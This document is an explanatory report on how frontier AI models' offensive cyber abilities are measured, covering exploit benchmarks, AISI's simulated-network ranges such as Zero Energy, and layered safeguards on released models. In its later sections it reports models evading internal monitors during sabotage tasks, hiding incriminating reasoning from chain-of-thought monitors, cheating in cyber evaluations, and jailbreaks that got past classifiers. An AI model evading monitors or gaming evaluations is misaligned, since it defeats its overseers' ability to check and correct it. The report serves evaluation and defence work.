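| Model | Flags captured through any flaw | Captured through the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
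| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

These are results from May 2026, with safeguards disabled. (When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5.)

The middle column is the official score, which counts only flags captured through the intended flaw because a benchmark has to give every model the same problem. The first column also counts flags captured through other flaws, and it may matter more to someone worried about attacks. GPT-5.5 captured a flag through a different flaw 90 times, often after finding a more useful weakness while analyzing the intended one. In a few cases, a model abandoned the intended flaw as unusable and searched for another. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are much closer in the first column than in the middle one. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better even on the official score, with 22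 successes to Mythos Preview's 12.

The two benchmarks also show why percentages from different tests are hard to compare. Mythos Preview fully exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench. In ExploitGym, with defences on, it exploited 17 of 185, or 9%. The model and the type of target were the same, but ExploitBench provided the patch and allowed three runs, while ExploitGym allowed one two-hour run and may include flaws that nobody can exploit.

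Both tests start from a known flaw. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) instead tests whether models can find bugs, using 344 cases in V8, the Linux kernel and SpiderMonkey, Firefox's equivalent of V8. During its runs, the models also found three vulnerabilities outside the set, for which Google paid a $20,000 reward.

### Contamination

OpenAI reported Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench less than four months after Lee and Brumley published their results. The benchmark was then saturated and could no longer distinguish Astra from a stronger successor.

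OpenAI also had good reason to suspect contamination. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and researchers have written about how to exploit some of them. Lee and Brumley also published their code and the records of every run by a publicly available model. A later model could have learned from any of this.

To guard against memorisation, Lee and Brumley's checks change the memory layout each time, so an exploit that uses an address copied from an old write-up fails. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses of this sort, and none earned credit. But a model could still remember the general approach from a write-up and work out the changing details afresh. Lee and Brumley saw models recall techniques, much as a human expert would, and did not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

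OpenAI then tested both models on 20 newer V8 flaws, which had become public between June and August 2026. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol here was in the last stage of an exploit, running code of its own choosing, and it used far fewer tokens. These results reflect the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. The ordinary version of Astra has tighter safeguards.

Each of the 20 flaws accounts for five percentage points, so the set can't measure small differences. The two zero-days Astra used along the way are better evidence against memorisation than the score, because nobody had published a solution to them.

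### FrontierCyber

A set of recent flaws gets old, and its owner has to keep replacing it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that mostly avoids known flaws. Irregular sets up current products, including phones, routers and databases, and plants nothing in them. It fixes what access and tools the model starts with and what it must achieve, such as reading the messages on a phone. A hidden flag becomes visible only if the model succeeds. (Some challenges use older versions with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately.)

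Nobody knows beforehand whether a target can be broken into, so Irregular has to estimate each challenge's difficulty. It considers factors such as how closely security researchers have examined the code and how strong the defences are, then sorts the challenges into four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It also places markers in the target to detect partial progress. For example, if the output of a model working inside a phone's browser includes the invented name of an app that the browser shouldn't be able to see, the model has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the flag.

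Real products change as their makers patch them, and a flaw can no longer be used to test discovery once somebody has reported it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. This keeps the comparison fair but makes it hard to track progress over several years.

Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Sol did about equally well in the first three bands, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular's predictions of difficulty were evidently rough, so the overall increase is more informative than the result in any one band.

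Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database and in the part of a common browser that runs web code. For the browser challenge, Irregular had disabled the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack. It concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI, however, had reported that Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and took control of the computer. Both can be true, since OpenAI's result came from an expert-led assessment and Irregular's from fixed challenges, and the two companies may define "hardened" differently. Irregular worked with OpenAI, but its conclusion supports the Critical rating less than OpenAI's own tests do.

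### The cyber time horizon

Benchmarks saturate, so their scores are a poor guide to the speed of progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a measure that can compare models of very different ability. It defines the length of each narrow task as the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then used each model's success rates to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time.

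The horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, measured in the time a human takes, not the model. It applies only to tasks like those in the set. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and complete others that people find hard.

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year at the earlier rate and 5.9 at the later one, so a 16-minute horizon would become 45 or 94 minutes, respectively, after a year.

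Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either curve predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and it gave no new doubling time because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take a person more than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and if a model hardly ever fails on tasks up to that length, nobody can calculate the length at which it would start to fail.

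The February estimate of 4.7 months is also less precise than it appears. Leaving out any one model moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 a year. Lyptus Research, which tested tasks with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is a factor of 4.3 a year. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or a factor of about 7 a year, from METR's data on software tasks. In all three estimates, the horizon grows several times over each year, but the tasks and methods differ too much to average the figures.

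### What the scaffold contributes

A score reflects the model and its scaffold together, though people tend to credit it to the model alone. Riegler and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with a model of 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run on a laptop. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it. Their full system combined copies of the model with a search for suspicious code patterns, a set of hand-picked inputs meant to crash programs, and a tool that detects memory errors.

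The full system found 9 of 9 flaws. When Riegler and colleagues removed the pattern search and the chosen inputs, the same model found 0 of 9 by the stricter test, which required it to produce an input that triggered the flaw. It found 2 by a looser test, which required it only to point to the right line of code. The full system's results came almost entirely from conventional tools. The model was credited with one flaw in that system, and another component had already found it.

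Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that they reached 9 of 9 after improving the system over five versions against the same nine flaws, and that an early version got a perfect score by reading the answers in the program's comments. The experiment also used only one model, so it can't show whether a larger one would have needed the tools. It is useful because it shows how misleading it would be to report the combined score as the model's own.

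Scaffolds also matter for strong models, though by varying amounts. In a second set of runs on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley sent the models reminders when they got stuck or stopped early. The number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in connection failures. With OpenAI's own coding software as the scaffold, GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code on one flaw, up from none. Mythos Preview did so on 18 with the plain scaffold. On these heavily defended targets, at least, the choice of model mattered far more than any change Lee and Brumley made to the scaffold.

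A scaffold with tools can also give a model ways to cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An automatic check can count cheating as a success unless someone reads the record of the run.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Critics doubted that the model was as exceptional as this implied, and two of their arguments concern measurement.

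In one test, all eight open models identified a flaw that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos Preview's main discoveries. One of the eight had 3.6 billion active parameters. The result shows that recognising this flaw did not require a frontier model. What else it shows depends on how much code the models had to search. Spotting a mistake in a passage that someone has already picked out is far easier than finding it somewhere in an operating system, and neither task involves writing an exploit. A fair comparison would give the open models the whole program and count their false alarms, because a model that marks every passage as suspicious will also mark every real flaw.

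In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced an exploit that ran its own code in 72.4% of attempts. The percentage counts attempts rather than flaws, so a model could score highly by using one easy flaw repeatedly. Anthropic noted that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs", and accounts of the results put the success rate without those two below 5%. The test took place in an imitation of Firefox with some of its defences missing, so it measured exploit writing under favourable conditions. It provided no evidence about discovery, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found the flaws.

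The critics are right about the 72.4%, but other evidence of a jump in exploit writing does not have the same weakness. The 18 successes on ExploitBench involved 18 different flaws, with V8's defences on. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. However, Anthropic helped outside researchers run some of these tests, because the researchers had no other way to use the model.

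Evidence on vulnerability discovery is hard to interpret. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had found and patched 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, so the model was useful to an expert team. But the count doesn't show how many of those flaws a cheaper model would have found in the same code. A count of severe flaws also depends on who judges severity. The security researcher Patrick Garrity found that Mythos rated about 90% of its discoveries as highly severe, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to closer to 60%.

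### When tests understate ability

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's full ability through the scaffold, the instructions and the budget. Too little effort makes the score too low. AISI accepts this when it measures time horizons, limiting each task to 2.5 million tokens and using a simple scaffold so that results from different years remain comparable. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the six longest tasks under this limit, but solved it every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI's tests on simulated networks allow up to 100 million tokens, but even then more tokens would probably improve the results.

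Time and token budgets matter most for the strongest models. Wang and colleagues raised ExploitGym's time limit from two hours per task to six for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its roughly 15 exploits within half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new ones well after the second hour. A short time limit would therefore have understated the gap between them. AISI found that, for the same reason, raising its token limits changes both the scores and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

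A model may also fail because it refuses a task or gives up early. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks. Wang and colleagues had official permission to run it without the usual filters, but its training still led it to refuse some requests. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while its predecessor solved 15. It often stopped early after judging a flaw unusable, which better instructions might have prevented. An attacker can also use more than one model. Across all the ExploitGym runs, including the longer ones, at least one model succeeded on 239 tasks, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview alone in the standard test.

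Riegler and colleagues' experiment is a warning against giving models too much credit, but they agree with OpenAI that a developer's test result is only a lower bound on a model's capability. They recommend that developers publish each test's conditions with its score, so that others can see what nobody has tried yet.

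## Measuring complete attacks on simulated networks

Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are steps in an intrusion. To measure whole intrusions, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines with accounts and defences. The evaluator gives the model a starting point and an objective, such as control of a particular server, and the model has to work out how to get there.

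### What a range adds to single tasks

Short tasks usually specify which program to attack. In a range, the model has to choose its own targets, remember what it has learned over many hours, and notice when an earlier conclusion was wrong. Suppose a model has broken into a library's loans server and found a password there, but the accounts server rejects it. The password may be out of date or belong to someone without access to that server. A model that keeps trying it will make no progress, even if it has all the technical knowledge the attack requires.

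Occasional failures matter more in a long chain. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes the whole chain only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If it can notice a failure and retry the step once, with the same chance of success, it completes each step 99.75% of the time and the whole chain 92% of the time. This assumes that a failed step does no lasting damage, but on a real network it might alert someone.

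AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks and later moved to its own ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the public tasks were too simple and unrealistic and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

Short tasks can also make models look nearly equal when their abilities differ greatly. On short network-attack challenges from Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Zero Energy was harder as well as longer, so the need to link many steps may explain only part of the gap.

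### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In May a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported. An earlier report by gentic.news gave GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

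The designers of The Last Ones deliberately left a route through the network and defended it weakly. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems after someone had gained access to them. Many organisations have systems like this, including many of the clinics and local authorities that criminals used to think weren't worth the effort.

### Confidence intervals and repeated attempts

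Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. If it succeeds in 3 of 10, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. A model at the lower end would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, and a model at the upper end would succeed three times or fewer in only 2.5%.

The interval for 6 successes in 10 attempts is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for 3 in 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was better.

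An attacker can also try more than once. If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). But if the 30% is an estimate from 3 successes in 10 runs, it is uncertain, and the two ends of its interval give chances of 29% and more than 99%.

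Runs are independent if the result of one does not change the chance that the next succeeds. This is a reasonable assumption in a range if the evaluator restores the network before each run. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who might then change passwords or disconnect a machine, making later attempts harder. But an attacker who saves what a failed run discovered can make the next one easier.

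Success rates can also differ between networks. If a model can always break into three networks out of ten and can never break into the other seven, it has a 30% chance against a randomly chosen network, and making five attempts on that network doesn't raise that chance. Mythos Preview sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same network, so more attempts would probably have helped there, but this result doesn't show how much they would help on another network.

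### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. SpecterOps had also designed and built ranges for AISI's earlier research, according to the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The NCSC helped review the security architecture. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

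The network has three parts, for corporate work, management and research. Each has its own system of accounts and permissions, which makes it harder for an intruder who controls one part to take over the others. According to Help Net Security, other protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators with powerful accounts, signing or encryption of internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for malicious activity.

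According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers planted a route to the objective in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy. AISI therefore could not be sure that anyone could break into Zero Energy until a model did. Before then, a model's failure could have meant that there was no route to find, whereas failure on a range with a planted route means that the model missed something.

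The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and prove it by obtaining a reusable credential for its main administrator account. They started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. AISI told them the objective but gave no hints about how to reach it.

| Model | Successful runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Median time | Median cost |
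|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. The model used a median of 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs cover use of the model but not the work of setting up an attack. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. If that run counted as a failure, the lower end of GPT-6 Astra's interval would fall to 62%.

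The lower end of the confidence interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is about 74%, because a model with that success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only 2.5% of the time (0.735¹² ≈ 0.025). All twelve runs were on the same network, so they are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably break into Zero Energy, but much weaker evidence about the proportion of hardened networks it could break into. To estimate that proportion, AISI would need several networks, preferably from different designers.

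AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the systems that blocked them, design experiments to test those hypotheses, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour suggests that the models were doing more than repeating familiar attacks, and it's relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which mentions novel attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its launch in November, and AISI said the results supported that rating for both Astra models.

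The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had already raised its forecasts during the year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. GPT-6 Astra came out only five months after Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones.

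### How far the result applies to real networks

An error in the range's router limits what Zero Energy can show about breaking in from outside. The models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, though they still had no login credentials. AISI described their starting point as "assumed compromise", in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

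The test therefore covered the later stages of an intrusion but not first access. This somewhat weakens the support for the Critical rating, because the relevant condition in OpenAI's framework requires an attack from start to finish. Getting in may not be much of an obstacle in practice, though, since most real intruders use ordinary routes such as phishing and stolen accounts. The error was also in the range itself, so it doesn't easily explain why both Astra models succeeded where Sol failed. AISI plans to correct the error and to test future models from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

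The lack of a security team is probably a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack. GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost two days. On a well-run network, defenders could have used that time to disconnect machines, block accounts and change passwords, and the model would have had to adapt to each change.

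AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, makes it harder for an intruder to steal login secrets. The models' objective was to obtain a credential, so Credential Guard might have slowed them down, but AISI would have to repeat the test with it on to know by how much. The machines also lacked patches released from September onwards, so the network was at least two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. This limitation matters less for the many real organisations that are further behind than for companies that patch promptly.

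The network differed from a typical company's in other ways, not all of which made the test easier. It was small, had no real users, and did not use cloud services to manage identities, as most organisations now do. The models may be better or worse at attacking cloud systems. But Zero Energy also had no forgotten old equipment and no employees who might open a malicious attachment. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

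AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results apply mainly to people who might use such a model without them, such as a vetted customer or a thief who copied the model. The results also matter for unauthorised action by a model, because an attack that the model starts itself does not depend on safeguards letting a user's request through.

Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI kept them off the internet, where an attacker could look things up and download tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had tightened its internet controls that autumn after agents in an earlier test acted against real people. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model might also have improved the results. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity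 test* (2026), AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

That description is right for Zero Energy, where more effort could only have produced faster or cheaper successes. It does not necessarily hold for defended networks, because a model that takes over an unwatched network every time could still fail regularly against a good security team.

### The conclusions of AISI and the NCSC

AISI concluded that both Astra models can autonomously take over a simulated, hardened company network with no known attack path. It considered this substantial progress but did not claim that criminals could now do the same to real companies. An attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace the defenders. AISI also did not measure uplift, meaning how much Astra would help a human attacker.

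Responding for the NCSC in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some proportion of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

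Haigh's judgement goes further than AISI's because he combined the test result with the NCSC's knowledge of how real organisations protect themselves. His inference is reasonable, because a model that can take over a network that follows many good practices can probably take over some that follow few. The NCSC did not estimate the proportion, and one simulated network would not have been enough to do so.

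He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine both give his recommendations, which include the following:

- Take systems off the open internet if they don't need to be there, and know who is responsible for the rest.
- Patch vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.
- Monitor continuously for intruders, and be able to isolate and recover affected systems.
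- Disconnect or replace old internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor.
- Use passkeys where possible, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent. The simulated company, Zero Energy, already protected its administrators' accounts, and the models still got through. It had nobody watching for intruders and ready to act. This suggests that an organisation with good basic protections but no out-of-hours monitoring has more reason to pay for monitoring than to add more protections like Zero Energy's.

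### AgentCyberRange

Outsiders cannot repeat AISI's tests because AISI has not made its ranges public. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe an open alternative they built at Fudan University in China. One part contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and tests whether a model can gain a foothold. The other contains 8 company-like networks with 156 machines in total and tests what a model can do after gaining a foothold. Some of the machines have no vulnerabilities, so not everything the model finds is a target.

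Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems, each consisting of a model and a scaffold. The best was GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's coding software, which completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more detailed hints, it completed 33.0% and 46.3%.

Hints roughly doubled GPT-5.5's score on the web tasks, so it had trouble finding the flaws there as well as exploiting them. On the network tasks, hints could include the network's layout and vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of those tasks with hints, which suggests that it also had trouble carrying out attacks whose outline it already knew. Its results varied from run to run, and it often failed tasks that required several linked steps.

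The 31.7% figure and GPT-5.5's 3 successes in 10 on The Last Ones measure different things. AISI counted attempts that completed the whole attack, while Liu and colleagues counted tasks across eight networks, so a model could score 31.7% without completely taking over any of them. They concluded in June 2026 that existing systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". Zero Energy has since provided a counterexample, though on one network with nobody defending it.

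AgentCyberRange has more networks than any single AISI range, and anyone can check its results. But its tasks are public, so contamination is a risk. Using both public and private ranges would be sensible, because large gains on the public networks would be more convincing if the same model also improved on private ones it could not have seen.

### Tests against active defenders

Some of the networks in AgentCyberRange contain antivirus software and decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Some of these networks also include an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that AI systems sometimes changed their attacks to get past a machine's defences. The systems also set off decoys and left warning signs, so an attentive security team would often have had something to investigate.

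Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that an automated defender, which closed connections and changed rules during an attack, greatly reduced attackers' success rate, to between 0% and 55% depending on the configuration. In several configurations modelled on military networks, the defender prevented every attack. The company promotes its own technology for this purpose, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. Even if the results are accurate, they vary too much to support a general estimate of an automated defender's effect. They do suggest that success rates from networks without active defenders can't be applied directly to networks that have them.

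Models' ability to avoid detection may also be improving more slowly than their other skills, since Astra was hardly better at it than Sol in Irregular's short challenges. If the same is true on a whole network, a security team could still notice many of a model's attacks even if individual protections cannot stop it.

Evaluators could run Zero Energy with and without a human team defending the network, and record when the team first notices the intruder, when it intervenes, and whether the model recovers. The speed of both the model and the team would matter. In GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, a team that noticed the attack within the first hour would have had more than four hours to stop it, but a company that checks its alerts only in the morning could have lost its research network overnight.

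## Safeguards on released models

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. Customers using the same models through OpenAI's ordinary service must get past several layers of safeguards to get help with an attack. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it uses several layers so that when one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff.

### One request through the layers

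Suppose someone asks GPT-6 Astra for a program that copies every reader's loan records from the library system described earlier. They could be a thief or a tester the library has hired.

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, though it can also refuse only part of a request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a method, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, that trains the model to be as helpful as it safely can when a request might be innocent or harmful. In such a case, Astra might explain which check is missing and how to add it, but not write the program that collects the records.

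Separate automatic checks, called classifiers, also examine the conversation. OpenAI built Astra's safeguards on those of GPT-5.6, which checked conversations in two steps, according to a summary by the AI security company NeuralTrust. A fast classifier first picked out conversations that touched on cyber or biology. A second model, trained to apply OpenAI's policy, then blocked any answer it judged to break that policy.

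Other classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. If a classifier detects one, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

The user might also spread his questions over several days, and no single conversation would then reveal what he was building. OpenAI says it improved Astra's safeguards so that they are better able to take earlier conversations into account. OpenAI also treats some accounts as higher risk. For these accounts, Astra refuses some requests it would answer for other people, and the monitoring systems cover more of the user's activity.

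If a user gets the program he asked for despite the safeguards, OpenAI can still find the abuse later in its records and act against him. OpenAI warns developers who build on its models that it may temporarily revoke their access if suspicious cyber activity passes set thresholds.

The extra layers add less protection if they make the same mistakes. If three layers each missed 10% of malicious requests independently, together they would miss 0.1%. But if 5% of malicious requests looked exactly like ordinary work, adding more layers that check the same text would not catch them. Activation classifiers and account histories are valuable because they use different information.

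### Fallback in Fable 5, refusals and pauses in Astra

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes to vetted users, while Claude Fable 5 is for the public. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and the user is told.

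This fallback is the default only in Anthropic's own apps. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), a developer who connects to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal labelled with the reason and has to decide what the program should do next.

The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested the fallback on long exploitation tasks that he had permission to carry out, and told the Australian Computer Society's magazine that Fable 5 handed every turn to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public*). His result is useful because real attacks take many steps, while many tests of safeguards use a single question. However, it comes from one tester in the first days after release, and a more determined attacker might have found a way around the classifier. Anthropic added another classifier when Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a government-ordered suspension. *Anthropic's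 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the reported jailbreak, an input that got past the safeguards, in over 99% of cases, though this figure covers only that one known technique.

OpenAI has also used a fallback. Its *Cyber Safety* said the company might reroute suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests to the older GPT-5.2. With Astra, OpenAI relies on refusing the request or on slowing, pausing or stopping the work. Some of these interruptions come from a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. In another company's program, the task stops.

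Falling back to a weaker model for flagged requests makes false alarms less disruptive, because someone repairing a login page still gets an answer. It also limits the damage when the flag is correct, provided the weaker model is much less dangerous. On ExploitBench, Claude Opus 4.7, the version before Opus 4.8, completed no exploits, while Mythos Preview completed 18.

Sending cyber requests to a newer Opus model would be a weaker safeguard than sending them to an older one. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. Sending a request to Opus 5.5 would therefore reduce the ability to find flaws only slightly. This may be why Fable 5.2, released in November, still sends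 cyber requests to Opus 4.8, although it sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

Stopping the work makes more sense when the model itself is the danger. If an agent has begun to break into a system nobody told it to touch, giving the task to a weaker agent doesn't solve the problem. Asking the user to review the action helps if the user is honest, but a criminal would approve it.

OpenAI's monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger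 thezvi. Evading monitors when told to doesn't show that the models would hide anything of their own accord. But when the monitor flags nothing, that is now weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was with earlier models.

### Astra's refusal rate

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests not refused fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

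According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company builds fixed tests of this kind from adversarial requests written by other AI models, which were instructed to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI then runs the tests on the new model without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production. If the 91.5% comes from such a test, it measures only trained refusal, and the complete system should block more.

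The comparison with Sol also makes Astra look better than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that its older models score lower partly because the attackers wrote the requests to defeat them. Suppose a teacher makes an exam from questions that last year's class got wrong. This year's class will probably do better on it even if the two classes are equally good. OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacker that it had not used in training, which guards against Astra having merely learned one attacker's habits, but Astra still has the advantage of facing requests written to defeat older models.

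A persistent attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰), and a real attacker also learns from each refusal. OpenAI therefore runs another, more realistic test in which attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a given number of attempts. Astra improved on earlier models on this test too.

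The 91.5% figure also doesn't count harmless requests that the model refuses, so a model that refused everything would score 100% and be useless to defenders. The figure doesn't measure how serious the help was in the cases that got through, or how often ordinary users ask for such help.

Refusals can become less reliable from one model version to the next. OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance decline in GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, so it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. It also planned to reduce cyber refusals only for a small, separately approved group.

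SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a large decline of this kind in biology. The research organisation tested an early version of the model with its biology classifiers off. Unlike earlier models, it rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to prevent biological misuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every time. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers or other safeguards around the model would have compensated for its training. Outside testers would have missed the fault if OpenAI had given them only the complete system.

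### Why cyber requests are hard to filter

A thief and a security tester hired by a library could ask a model for the same program in the same words. The model cannot reliably tell them apart even if the tester pastes in his contract, because the thief could paste in a forged one.

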